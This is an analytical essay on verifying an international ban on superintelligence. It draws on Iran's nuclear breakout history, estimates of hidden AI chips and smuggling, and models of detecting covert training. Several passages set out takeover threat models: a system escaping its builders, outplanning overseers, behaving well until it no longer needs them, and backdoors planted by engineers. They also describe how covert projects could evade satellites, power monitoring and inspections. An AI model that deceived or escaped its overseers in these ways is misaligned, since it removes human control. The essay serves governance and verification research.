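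The estimates also depended on assumptions that outsiders could dispute. Before the deal, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington non-proliferation group, calculated that Iran might need as little as 1.0 to 1.6 months to make the uranium for a bomb, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*. The calculation assumed that Iran would use all of its uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent, under ideal conditions. Analysts also disagreed about how quickly Iran could rearrange its centrifuges, how many would break and how much uranium it would waste. They knew the first-generation machines fairly well, and the United States reportedly ran some to test its assumptions, but they had much less information about newer models.

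A harder problem was that the one-year figure covered only declared sites. The IAEA would almost certainly have caught Iran enriching to weapons grade at those sites, so the US government long thought that Iran would more likely use secret ones. In 2021, a State Department official defended the figure to the Congressional Research Service as a useful way to structure negotiations and as "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically".

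That defence concedes a lot. A stronger one is that negotiators also addressed the risk of secret sites directly. They could calculate breakout time for declared plants because they knew what was in them, but they could not do so for secret plants that might not exist. Making the declared route slow and visible left secret sites as the main remaining risk, which the additional protocol and the monitoring of centrifuge parts were there to address. IAEA and American officials said they were confident of detecting a breakout at secret sites too. Neither has publicly described any evidence of secret enrichment for weapons, although this cannot show how well they would have detected it.

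Opponents also objected that the one-year breakout time would not last. The limits that produced it were due to start expiring in January 2026, and breakout time would then have shortened even if Iran had complied fully.

### Iran since 2018

President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while Iran was still within its main limits. A year later Iran began to exceed those limits in steps, which it announced to the IAEA in advance and offered to reverse in return for sanctions relief. By June 2020 estimates of breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. In March 2022 the State Department put it at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said "probably less than one week".

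Iran had by then enriched uranium to 60 per cent. In the simplified model, that leaves only about one unit of work, which 5,000 old centrifuges could do in four days. Iran had also learned to run better centrifuges. State Department officials said that because Iran could not unlearn this, its breakout time would stay below a year even if it returned to all the old limits.

These breaches were detected almost immediately, but the response was weak. The United States had already left the deal and reimposed sanctions, so it had less left to threaten Iran with, and six years of pressure and talks did not restore the limits. Meanwhile, inspectors were losing sight of the programme. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its additional protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to them. In June 2022 it removed the IAEA's JCPOA monitoring equipment. The IAEA says it can never reconstruct its record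 of how many centrifuges Iran made in the meantime.

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. American intelligence had assessed that year that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so the attackers were responding at least partly to what Iran could do quickly. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

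Nobody outside Iran has since verified what happened to the uranium. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent when the war began. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. This fits the estimate of up to ten bombs in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that at the end of July 2025 the agency reminded Iran of the agency's one-month goal for checking such material and said that a check was overdue. By November 2026, about 17 months had passed without a check.

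Inspectors' access improved for a while and then collapsed. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reported that by late February 2026 they had visited almost all of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to look inside, but Iran did not let it. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that by June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station, and the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

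That month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections have resumed only at Bushehr. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency had still not inspected the Isfahan plant or confirmed its exact location, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026).

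The strikes very probably lengthened breakout time at the known plants. American and Iranian officials both said in spring 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. But the strikes also led to the loss of the inspections that could confirm this was still true. States that bomb a suspicious facility may afterwards know less about what survived.

### What carries over to AI

The same arithmetic applies fairly well to AI. AI chips correspond to centrifuges, the machines that inspectors can count. The time a project needs is again the remaining work divided by the speed of its machines. Existing AI models resemble stocks of enriched uranium, because a project that starts from a model close to the forbidden level has already done much of the work. Judging by the Iranian numbers, a limit on chips alone would probably add less time than its drafters might hope if very capable models stayed available.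 One proposal for an AI pause would copy the JCPOA's design for this reason.

But AI has no agreed significant quantity. The 25 kg figure rests on the physics of uranium, and it was the same in 2022 as in 2001. Nobody knows how many FLOP superintelligence would take, and the number changes as methods improve. If the uranium needed for a bomb had fallen by two-thirds every year, as the computation needed for a given AI capability has, 25 kg would have become less than 1 kg after three years. Inspection goals based on 25 kg would soon have been useless, because inspectors would have had to detect ever smaller thefts. Iran's better centrifuges caused a mild version of this problem.

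A better AI model can help researchers build its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not speed up the centrifuges that make more of it. Estimates of Iran's breakout time could assume a constant rate of work, but that assumption would make an estimate for AI too long, perhaps by a large margin. The IAEA dealt with its own uncertainty by assuming that a violator had already finished every step except the one the agency was timing. Inspectors of an AI ban could likewise assume that a covert project already has the best known methods and a capable team, but they would still have to guess how much the project's own models would speed up its work.

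## Which violation would be decisive, and could a single hidden training run be enough?

Inspectors of a superintelligence ban would have no equivalent of nuclear inspectors' 25 kg threshold. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that chemical weapons inspectors can check for sarin, which has no civilian use. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Their rules would also become outdated faster, since AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas inspection procedures for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997.

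The nearest AI equivalent of a significant quantity is a combination of chips, methods and trained models. A violation is significant if it gives a project enough of these to reach superintelligence before other states could stop it. So 10,000 hidden chips might be nearly harmless one year and decisive a few years later, when the project has better methods and models available.

### Four violations and when the clock starts

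| Violation | What the project gains | What it still needs | When breakout time starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting chips | Computing power that inspectors cannot see | Methods, a model and time to train | When the first chips go missing or undeclared |
| Forbidden research on algorithms | More capability from each chip | Chips and a training run | When the team starts work, which outsiders can rarely date |
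| A training run above the limit | A new model | Perhaps several more runs | When the run starts, or earlier if the project hid chips for it |
| Running many copies of a strong model as AI researchers | Better methods, perhaps very quickly | Chips to test the methods and train a successor | When the copies start the forbidden work |

Diverting chips leaves a project furthest from superintelligence, because the chips do nothing until someone runs them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) distinguishes three sources of chips for a violation: monitored data centres whose owners misuse them, new chips that never reach a monitored site, and old chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to keep control of monitored and newly made chips even if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. In the worst case, governments can halt chip production or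 cut the power to a data centre. Undeclared old chips are the weak point, because a project that needs fewer chips can use a smaller building, which is harder to find. The analysis covers only specialised AI chips and sets aside legal and political obstacles, so it is probably optimistic about monitored and newly made chips.

Forbidden research is much harder to place on this scale. Most discoveries make training somewhat more efficient, but a single one could make the limits on chips irrelevant. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that algorithms and data are harder to track than chips. In a discussion of Plan A under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely, on the grounds that about 90 per cent of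 algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. A third asked what would happen if only the US and Chinese governments knew such an algorithm. Each could then secretly run many superintelligences, and the deal would survive only if both chose not to.

How much a training run above the limit matters depends on its size and on whether it starts from an existing model. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the maximum in their draft agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that maximum. A secret run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP that started from scratch would therefore break the agreement but might well produce a model weaker than those anyone can download. A run that improved a strong existing model could achieve much more with the same computation, which is why the draft sets a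 limit ten times lower for post-training.

Running copies of an existing model as researchers comes closest to superintelligence, if the model can already do most AI research. It can begin without a new training run, and perhaps without hidden chips. The comparison with uranium fails here because anyone who has the weights (a trained model's parameter values) can skip the computation that produced them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights.

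This violation is also hard to recognise. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new AI than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. Their draft mostly leaves aside the harder problem, which has since become more pressing. By October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had written in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering, and that the early stages of AI improving AI were arguably already visible.

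A real covert project would probably commit several of these violations in sequence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that small violations of different kinds could combine into a large one. Breakout time runs from the earliest violation, but other states gain that extra time only if they can detect the early violations. Suppose the invented 24-month project spends its first 18 months gathering chips and its last six on training, and a response takes nine months. If inspectors can detect only the training, the response will come three months too late even if they notice the training on its first day.

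### The case that one run could be decisive

Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people generally credit with limiting the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. A nuclear treaty can fail four times and still be worth having. The claim that a superintelligence ban cannot fail once rests on three premises:

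1. One hidden run could take a project from AI that other states can cope with to AI that they cannot, before they have time to respond. Either capability rises abruptly during the run, or the new model automates AI research and its improvements compound.
2. The resulting system would give its owner lasting dominance, or it would escape its owner's control.
3. Nobody could reverse either outcome.

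An abrupt rise in capability during training is hard to rule out, because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. That argument rests on ignorance, and a stronger one is that AI progress could compound. AI that could do research as well as its makers could be copied as many times as the available chips allow, and each improvement would speed up the next. Scher and colleagues think such a feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also acknowledge that the whole idea has serious sceptics.

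If capability jumps during the run, inspectors have only until the run ends. If it compounds afterwards, the project must keep its chips busy with experiments and successor models, which gives other states more chances to notice. A single run would then be "enough" only in the sense that it started a process too fast to interrupt, and that process would include more runs.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the first state with superintelligence could achieve dominance by using threats or force to stop every other AI programme, which would make its lead permanent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that, to dominate a nuclear power, superintelligence would have to undermine that rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts fear that AI could do this by finding and destroying submarines and mobile missile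 launchers, or by creating an impenetrable missile defence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes this "strategic monopoly" from a lesser "subnuclear dominance", in which a state has, for example, a cyberweapon that can suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure but not its nuclear deterrent. Subnuclear dominance would be very dangerous, but it would not obviously be permanent, because the rival could still threaten retaliation. The premise about dominance therefore seems to require a strategic monopoly.

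A system could escape human control without defeating a rival's missiles. If a system pursues aims of its own and can outplan the people overseeing it, they may be unable to switch it off or correct it. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with superintelligence might rise to the top of an international hierarchy, but that a system beyond human control might take that place instead.

### Objections and replies

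Developers usually need many experiments, failed attempts and earlier models before the final training run of a frontier model. At the speeds assumed in MIRI's draft, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If a covert team used nine-tenths of that on experiments, an illustrative but not unreasonable share, it would have about 3 × 10^25 FLOP left for its final model. The team might still fail, and secrecy would make it hard to consult outside experts about the cause.

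However, others may already have done much of this work. A project that starts from published methods and a stolen or downloaded model can use the results of earlier experiments without repeating them. The objection is therefore strong if the team starts with the public models of 2025, but weak if it starts with a model close to automating research.

Other doubts concern whether a state could turn superintelligence into power. Sceptics note that it would still have to procure and manufacture the weapons a superintelligence designs. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that AI advances are unlikely to lead quickly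 to military dominance. A state that wanted an army of drones would have to build factories for it, and these would be conspicuous in a world that had restricted AI.

Some routes to power, such as cyberattacks, need little industrial capacity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists as an open question whether a project could gain a decisive advantage through propaganda and persuasion alone. A world that had followed Plan A would also already be full of data centres and robots, so a secret superintelligence might take over existing equipment instead of building its own. Nobody has evidence that settles whether a single hidden training run would be enough. The historical comparisons favour the sceptics, but none of them involves a technology that can plan.

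A lead may also be lost to theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot prevent state hackers from stealing their models with current security, so a rival might soon have the same system. This helps only if the rival learns which project to steal from while there is still time. If nobody can control the system, a successful theft also creates a second uncontrollable system.

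Most of these objections are about dominance, and they are weaker if the system escapes. An escaped system needs no cooperation from its builder, who may not know that anything has gone wrong. A hurried, inexperienced team is less likely to conquer its rivals but probably more likely to lose control of its system. The escaped system would still need chips and electricity, and for some time it would need people to maintain them. Locating most of the world's AI chips under a ban would leave the system fewer places to run, which might slow it down, but would offer little protection if it behaved well until it no longer needed its builder.

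One hidden training run could be enough if the project already had a very strong model, current methods and the chips to use what it trained. It is very unlikely to be enough for a team starting from scratch just above MIRI's limit. Inspectors could not measure how close a project was, because nobody knows how far existing models are from automating AI research. A cautious agreement would therefore treat any large secret effort to train a frontier model further, or to use one for AI research, as decisive. It could treat a small excess over the limit as a serious breach that still leaves time to argue.

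### A rival's dominance and the loss of human control

A government may want to ban superintelligence because a rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or because it might be impossible to control. Rendall and colleagues treat these as separate dangers, and they lead to different standards of verification.

If states fear domination by a rival, the decisive moment is when the rival could use its advantage. Suppose the hypothetical project finishes training after 24 months and then needs another 12 to turn superintelligence into usable military power. If other states need nine months to respond, they could detect the project as late as month 27 and still prevent domination. They might also offset the violation in other ways, such as stealing the model or protecting their nuclear forces. A government with only this fear would worry much less about its own laboratories than about its rival's.

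If the fear is loss of control, a violation has to be stopped before the system is created, which means detecting it by month 15. Other countries could not undo the harm by catching up. It also matters little who is responsible, because a careless ally or a government's own secret agency could do the same harm as an enemy. Inspectors would have to watch all of them equally closely, which many governments would find harder to accept than inspections of a rival.

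Fear of dominance can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified worries about a first strike could still make states quick to use force in a crisis. A suspected violation might therefore be nearly as destabilising as a real one, so inspectors would need to clear compliant projects as well as detect violations.

The two fears also affect whether states would agree to be checked. Daley argues that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". In his view, even an agreement to declare large training runs, a weaker bargain than a ban, is attractive only if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that expected to win such a monopoly would have no reason to join, even if its rival welcomed the agreement, because giving warning would take away part of its advantage.

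A ban would require the leader to give up even more, so fear of a rival's dominance is a poor basis for one if either side is confident of winning. Fear of losing control of the AI could give both sides a common interest, because the winner would suffer too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that advanced AI will probably have goals of its own, in which case using it to dominate other states may be fundamentally mistaken. Even a project that kept control might not serve the government that paid for it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* points out that an engineer could plant a backdoor in the system, and that whoever controlled the system might escape every political check.

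Governments that believed superintelligence is uncontrollable would have less reason to cheat, but they might still be tempted. Officials could think that an AI slightly above the agreed limit would be safe and useful, or that their own scientists would be more careful than others. Since nobody knows how capable an AI could become before control failed, a series of such exceptions could produce the uncontrollable AI they all wanted to avoid. So the governments with the best reason to sign a ban would also have the least room for a missed violation.

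## How much computing power could be hidden, and how soon would it be noticed?

If inspectors can tell what the chips in declared data centres are doing, a covert project has to use chips they never found. The size of this hidden stock largely determines how fast the project can work. Two groups have estimated it, but neither could check its estimate against experience, because nobody has ever tried to locate all the world's AI chips.

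### Estimates of the hidden stock

MIRI expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. One MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, but introduces the guess with "Nobody knows" and doesn't base it on a calculation. Owners might hide chips before the agreement took effect, or somebody might pool large numbers of gaming processors, although the researcher thinks others would easily notice the pooling.

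MIRI also expects the hidden stock to shrink as inspectors keep searching and chips wear out, but it knows of no good estimate of how long chips last. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's count of 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training a model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a chip in constant use would suffer a failure about once every six years. Engineers can repair some of these faults, so wear alone would probably take many years to use up a hidden stock.

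The AI Futures Project made a more formal estimate for Plan A in a supplement on covert projects. It assumes that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median of about 1.5 million.

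The forecasters had different intuitions about this estimate, and they say further research could improve it significantly. The condition about evidence also matters, because the United States might well suspect a diversion of this size but be unable to prove it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A could track down 98.5 per cent of chips, which would leave 1.5 per cent hidden, close to the pessimistic end of the forecasters' own range.

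Plan A's estimate of the number of hidden chips looks several times higher than MIRI's, but most of the difference comes from the number of chips in the world. If MIRI had the stock of late 2025 in mind, which was about 22 million H100-equivalents, its guess amounts to between 0.05 and 2.3 per cent of that stock, a wider range than Plan A's but centred on similar values. Even if the hidden share stays constant, the number of hidden chips rises each year as the stock grows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, four times the top of MIRI's range.

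### Smuggled chips as a test

American export controls offer the closest thing to real evidence. The United States has barred sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

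Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the first. The first is based on indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left for China. Epoch AI lowered that number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gives about 700,000.

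The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80, and was influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any other adjustment, 282,000 known chips would imply a total of 2.8 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent, but only about 350,000 at 80 per cent. Alleged diversions involving two companies, the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the known chips.

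The purchases and shipments that C4ADS (2026) found in public records add up to less than one per cent of the $2.5 billion of hardware in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million over about half a year, and 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

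The three estimates compare as follows. Each share is a fraction of an assumed world stock, which is 22 million H100-equivalents for MIRI and for smuggling, and 200 million for Plan A.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping a halt, MIRI's guess | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.3 per cent |
| Diverted before Plan A begins | 200,000–2.8 million | 0.1–1.4 per cent |
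| Smuggled to China by the end of 2025, Epoch AI | 290,000–1.6 million | 1.3–7.3 per cent |

Smugglers have therefore probably already moved a larger share of the world's chips than either group expects a covert project to hide. There are good reasons to expect a ban to work better than export controls. Chips that American law forbids exporting can be sold legally inside China, so smugglers mainly had to get them across the border. Under a ban, the chips would also have to stay hidden afterwards, both from inspectors with a right to look for them and from buyers and sellers in a market where owning them was illegal.

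In other ways, the comparison makes a ban look easier to verify than it would be. The smugglers were mostly traders who had to deceive manufacturers and customs officers in several countries. A government hiding chips already on its territory could skip that step, and it controls the police and customs records that investigators would ask for. It would also have plenty of notice, because negotiations over a ban would take time and everyone would know about them.

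The smuggled chips would be an obvious start to a hidden stock. Plan A would trace many chips through manufacturers' customer records, but for smuggled chips those records end at the front company that bought them. China could declare these chips when a ban began, but if it did not, they would already make up a hidden stock larger than MIRI's highest guess.

Chips made in China are missing from Western sales records too. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough advanced memory. That is small compared with world production, but not compared with the hidden shares in the table. Inspectors would need access to the records of Chinese factories as well as those of Nvidia and its suppliers.

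### What could give a project away

A project that starts with hidden chips may still be discovered later. Nobody has measured how quickly this would happen, so the speeds below are rough judgements.

| Channel | What it can reveal | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain accounts | That chips are missing, and roughly how many | Days at a monitored factory, years for old sales | Rarely shows where the chips went |
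| Satellite images and power data | Large sites, perhaps while workers are still building them | Weeks to months | Small sites resemble ordinary buildings |
| Inspections | What is inside a particular building | Days, once there is a suspect | Inspectors need to know where to look |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | What a project is for and who works on it | Anything from days to never | Depends on a few people's loyalty |

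Supply-chain accounts compare records that should agree. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. The same method works for whole countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

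This analysis appeared in September 2026, more than two and a half years after the start of the period it covered. That would be too late to respond to most of the projects that worry supporters of a ban. Inspectors could account for new chips much faster. MIRI suggests that they could install cameras in the factories, count parts at each stage of production and check that workers disposed of defective ones. Inspectors might then notice a missing batch within days. To trace chips sold years earlier, they would have to rely on whatever paperwork survived.

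Power and satellite data reveal large sites much more easily than small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 would need about 120 megawatts, plus the power lines and cooling equipment to support them. Scher and colleagues point out that even commercial satellite images show the power lines serving industrial plants with comparable needs. Such a site would also take months to build, so a satellite might reveal it before the first training run.

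Smaller sites are much harder to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 1 megawatt, similar to large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. They cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt worldwide, not counting other buildings that use as much electricity. If an automated search wrongly flagged one per cent of these data centres, inspectors would have 100 to 300 false leads to follow up. Detection also gets harder each year, because chips do more work for the same electricity.

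Power data are also less useful when the suspect is a government. Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to find unusual consumption in electricity records and then send someone to look. This should work well against a company, but if the state is running the project, its own utilities hold the records. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see power monitoring as a complement to satellites. A building that looks ordinary from above may still use too much electricity, and heat or other physical emissions can help reveal a site underground.

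Inspectors can determine what a building contains, but they can visit very few buildings. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each. If one of about 500 large data centres held a hidden cluster and inspectors chose 18 centres at random each year, they would have less than a 4 per cent chance of finding it in the first year. Inspections are therefore much better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. They can be useful even when the host refuses them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that other states could presume that a party that will not cooperate is hiding a violation.

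*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats satellites, power data and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a capable state could evade each of them. It relies more on people reporting what they know. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, which provided the computers. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. Any of these people could have revealed the project they worked on, as could the builders, electricians and suppliers whom the lists leave out. Whistleblower schemes and interviews also need no new technology, so governments could start them as soon as an agreement took effect.

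A covert project would choose its staff for loyalty, watch them closely and tell most of them very little. It may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. RAND expects that some people will still be needed, for instance to manage the project and to build and maintain data centres, but those workers may not know what the machines are for. MIRI instead suggests tracking the most important researchers, perhaps 500 people, to make sure none of them is working on a secret project. That would work only as long as a project needed them.

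National intelligence services do not need the suspect's cooperation, and RAND notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts four clandestine nuclear efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, or one every eight or nine years: Iraq's, Iran's, Syria's and the one North Korea restarted after its freeze. The count is a poor guide to how quickly other states would notice an AI project, because it leaves out how long each programme had already been running and any programme that stayed secret. Iraq's case is discouraging because inspectors learned how large its programme was only after the country had lost a war.

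Research leaves the fewest traces. According to MIRI, researchers used less computing power than 16 H100s provide to develop and test about two-thirds of the algorithmic innovations in one sample. A team working at that scale might need only a single room. Unless somebody talked or an intelligence service was already watching its members, other states might not learn of its work until it began training a large model.

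### Training spread over many small sites

Developers usually train a large model in one place, because its chips have to exchange data constantly. Newer methods reduce this traffic enough for distant sites to share the work over ordinary internet connections, so a project could avoid building anything big enough to be spotted by satellite. MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the draft agreement did not deal with this adequately. The agreement already forbade spreading a training run across several sites, but each site could be small enough to need no registration, and anyone caught with one could deny that it was part of something larger.

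MIRI therefore proposes that owners also register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its chips are slower. A violator would then need about five times as many sites. Each extra site brings more purchases, more visits from technicians and more chances for somebody to report it. MIRI adds that the initial search for chips would leave few to hide, and that inspectors who found one site might find evidence leading to the rest. It concludes that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret.

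The longer study by Rahman is less reassuring about governments. It rates each countermeasure separately against private groups and against states:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Limit on memory | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower schemes | High | Low |
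| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

None of these measures has a high rating against a state. Rahman acknowledges that no single tool would defeat a determined government but thinks that together they would make such projects detectable again. This is a plausible judgement, but nobody has tested it. The shorter MIRI analysis also assumed that a project would need tens of thousands of sites, whereas Rahman writes of hundreds or thousands, which a government could staff with far fewer people.

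Rahman and RAND differ on whistleblowers partly because they consider different arrangements. RAND describes a scheme in which the inspected state lets foreign officials regularly meet its AI workers in person. Rahman gives whistleblowers a low rating because a scheme run by one country cannot easily reach people inside another country's secret programme. A ban would need the kind of access RAND describes, which governments may or may not grant.

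### From a monthly chance to a cumulative one

A long project gives other states many chances to notice it. Suppose they have the same probability *p* of discovering it each month, and that each month is independent of the others. The project survives one month with probability 1 − *p* and survives *n* months in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that other states discover it within *n* months is therefore

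*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

The invented 24-month project from earlier had a warning window of 15 months. The formula gives these chances of discovery:

| Monthly chance | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 14 per cent | 26 per cent | 46 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 27 per cent | 47 per cent | 72 per cent | 79 per cent |
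| 30 per cent | 66 per cent | 88 per cent | 99 per cent | Over 99 per cent |

Even mediocre monitoring has a fairly good chance of detecting a covert project if given enough time. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent a month, other states would probably notice the project within two months and almost certainly within a year. At 5 per cent, they would have little better than an even chance of noticing it inside the warning window. No one knows which row is most accurate. A member of the AI Futures Project has said that by 2040 other states would very likely have detected a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, but that allows them more than a decade.

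Finishing sooner would not necessarily help a project stay hidden. Rahman points out that a faster operation needs more hardware, sites and money, and so is easier to see. If halving the project's length doubled the monthly chance of discovery from 10 to 20 per cent, the overall chance would barely change, from 72 per cent over twelve months to 74 per cent over six. The faster project would still be more dangerous, because other states would have less time to respond after discovering it.

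The formula also counts a first clue as proof. Epoch AI notes that in the Supermicro case, American officials put a hold on shipments to the front company long before an indictment made the allegations public. If governments need three months to turn a clue into evidence they will act on, only clues from the first 12 months of the 15-month window count. If the chance of finding a clue is 10 per cent a month, this delay lowers the chance of detection in time from 79 to 72 per cent.

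The formula's most serious weakness is its assumption that the chance of detection each month is independent of what happened in earlier months. Whatever hides a project in January will probably hide it in February as well. If its staff are loyal, its building looks ordinary and its chips never appeared in any register, another month of the same monitoring may add almost nothing to the chance of finding it.

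Suppose that one project in five is hidden too well for the existing channels ever to find, and that they have a 37.5 per cent chance each month of finding any other. Across all projects, the chance of discovery is still 30 per cent in the first month, and after three months it is 60 per cent, close to the formula's 66 per cent. But the chance of missing a project for a whole year is 20 per cent, compared with about 1.4 per cent under the formula. Nearly every project still undiscovered by then would be one that the channels cannot detect, so waiting longer would hardly help.

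Detection channels can fail together. Three independent channels that each had an 11 per cent chance of finding a project in a given month would together have about a 30 per cent chance that month, and a 99 per cent chance within a year. If all three relied on the same customs records, or on officials whom the same government had deceived, they might all succeed or fail together. Their combined chance would then be 11 per cent in a given month and 75 per cent within a year.

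Dependence between detection channels sometimes helps the inspectors. RAND observes that avoiding one channel may expose a project to another. A government hiding a data centre from satellites, for example, might have to hire one of a few specialised construction firms, whose employees could talk. A source of evidence that fails under different conditions is therefore more useful than another sensor of the same kind.

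A state that prepared before the ban would face hardly any of this monitoring at first. Plan A's estimate assumes a year of diversion before the deal begins. Intelligence services might notice something during that year, but there would be no auditors, registers or rights of inspection. If the 24-month project began 12 months before the ban, inspectors would arrive with only three months of the warning window left. Even if they had a 30 per cent chance of finding the project each month, independent of the other months, their chance of finding it in time would be 66 per cent.

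## How long would a covert project need to reach superintelligence?

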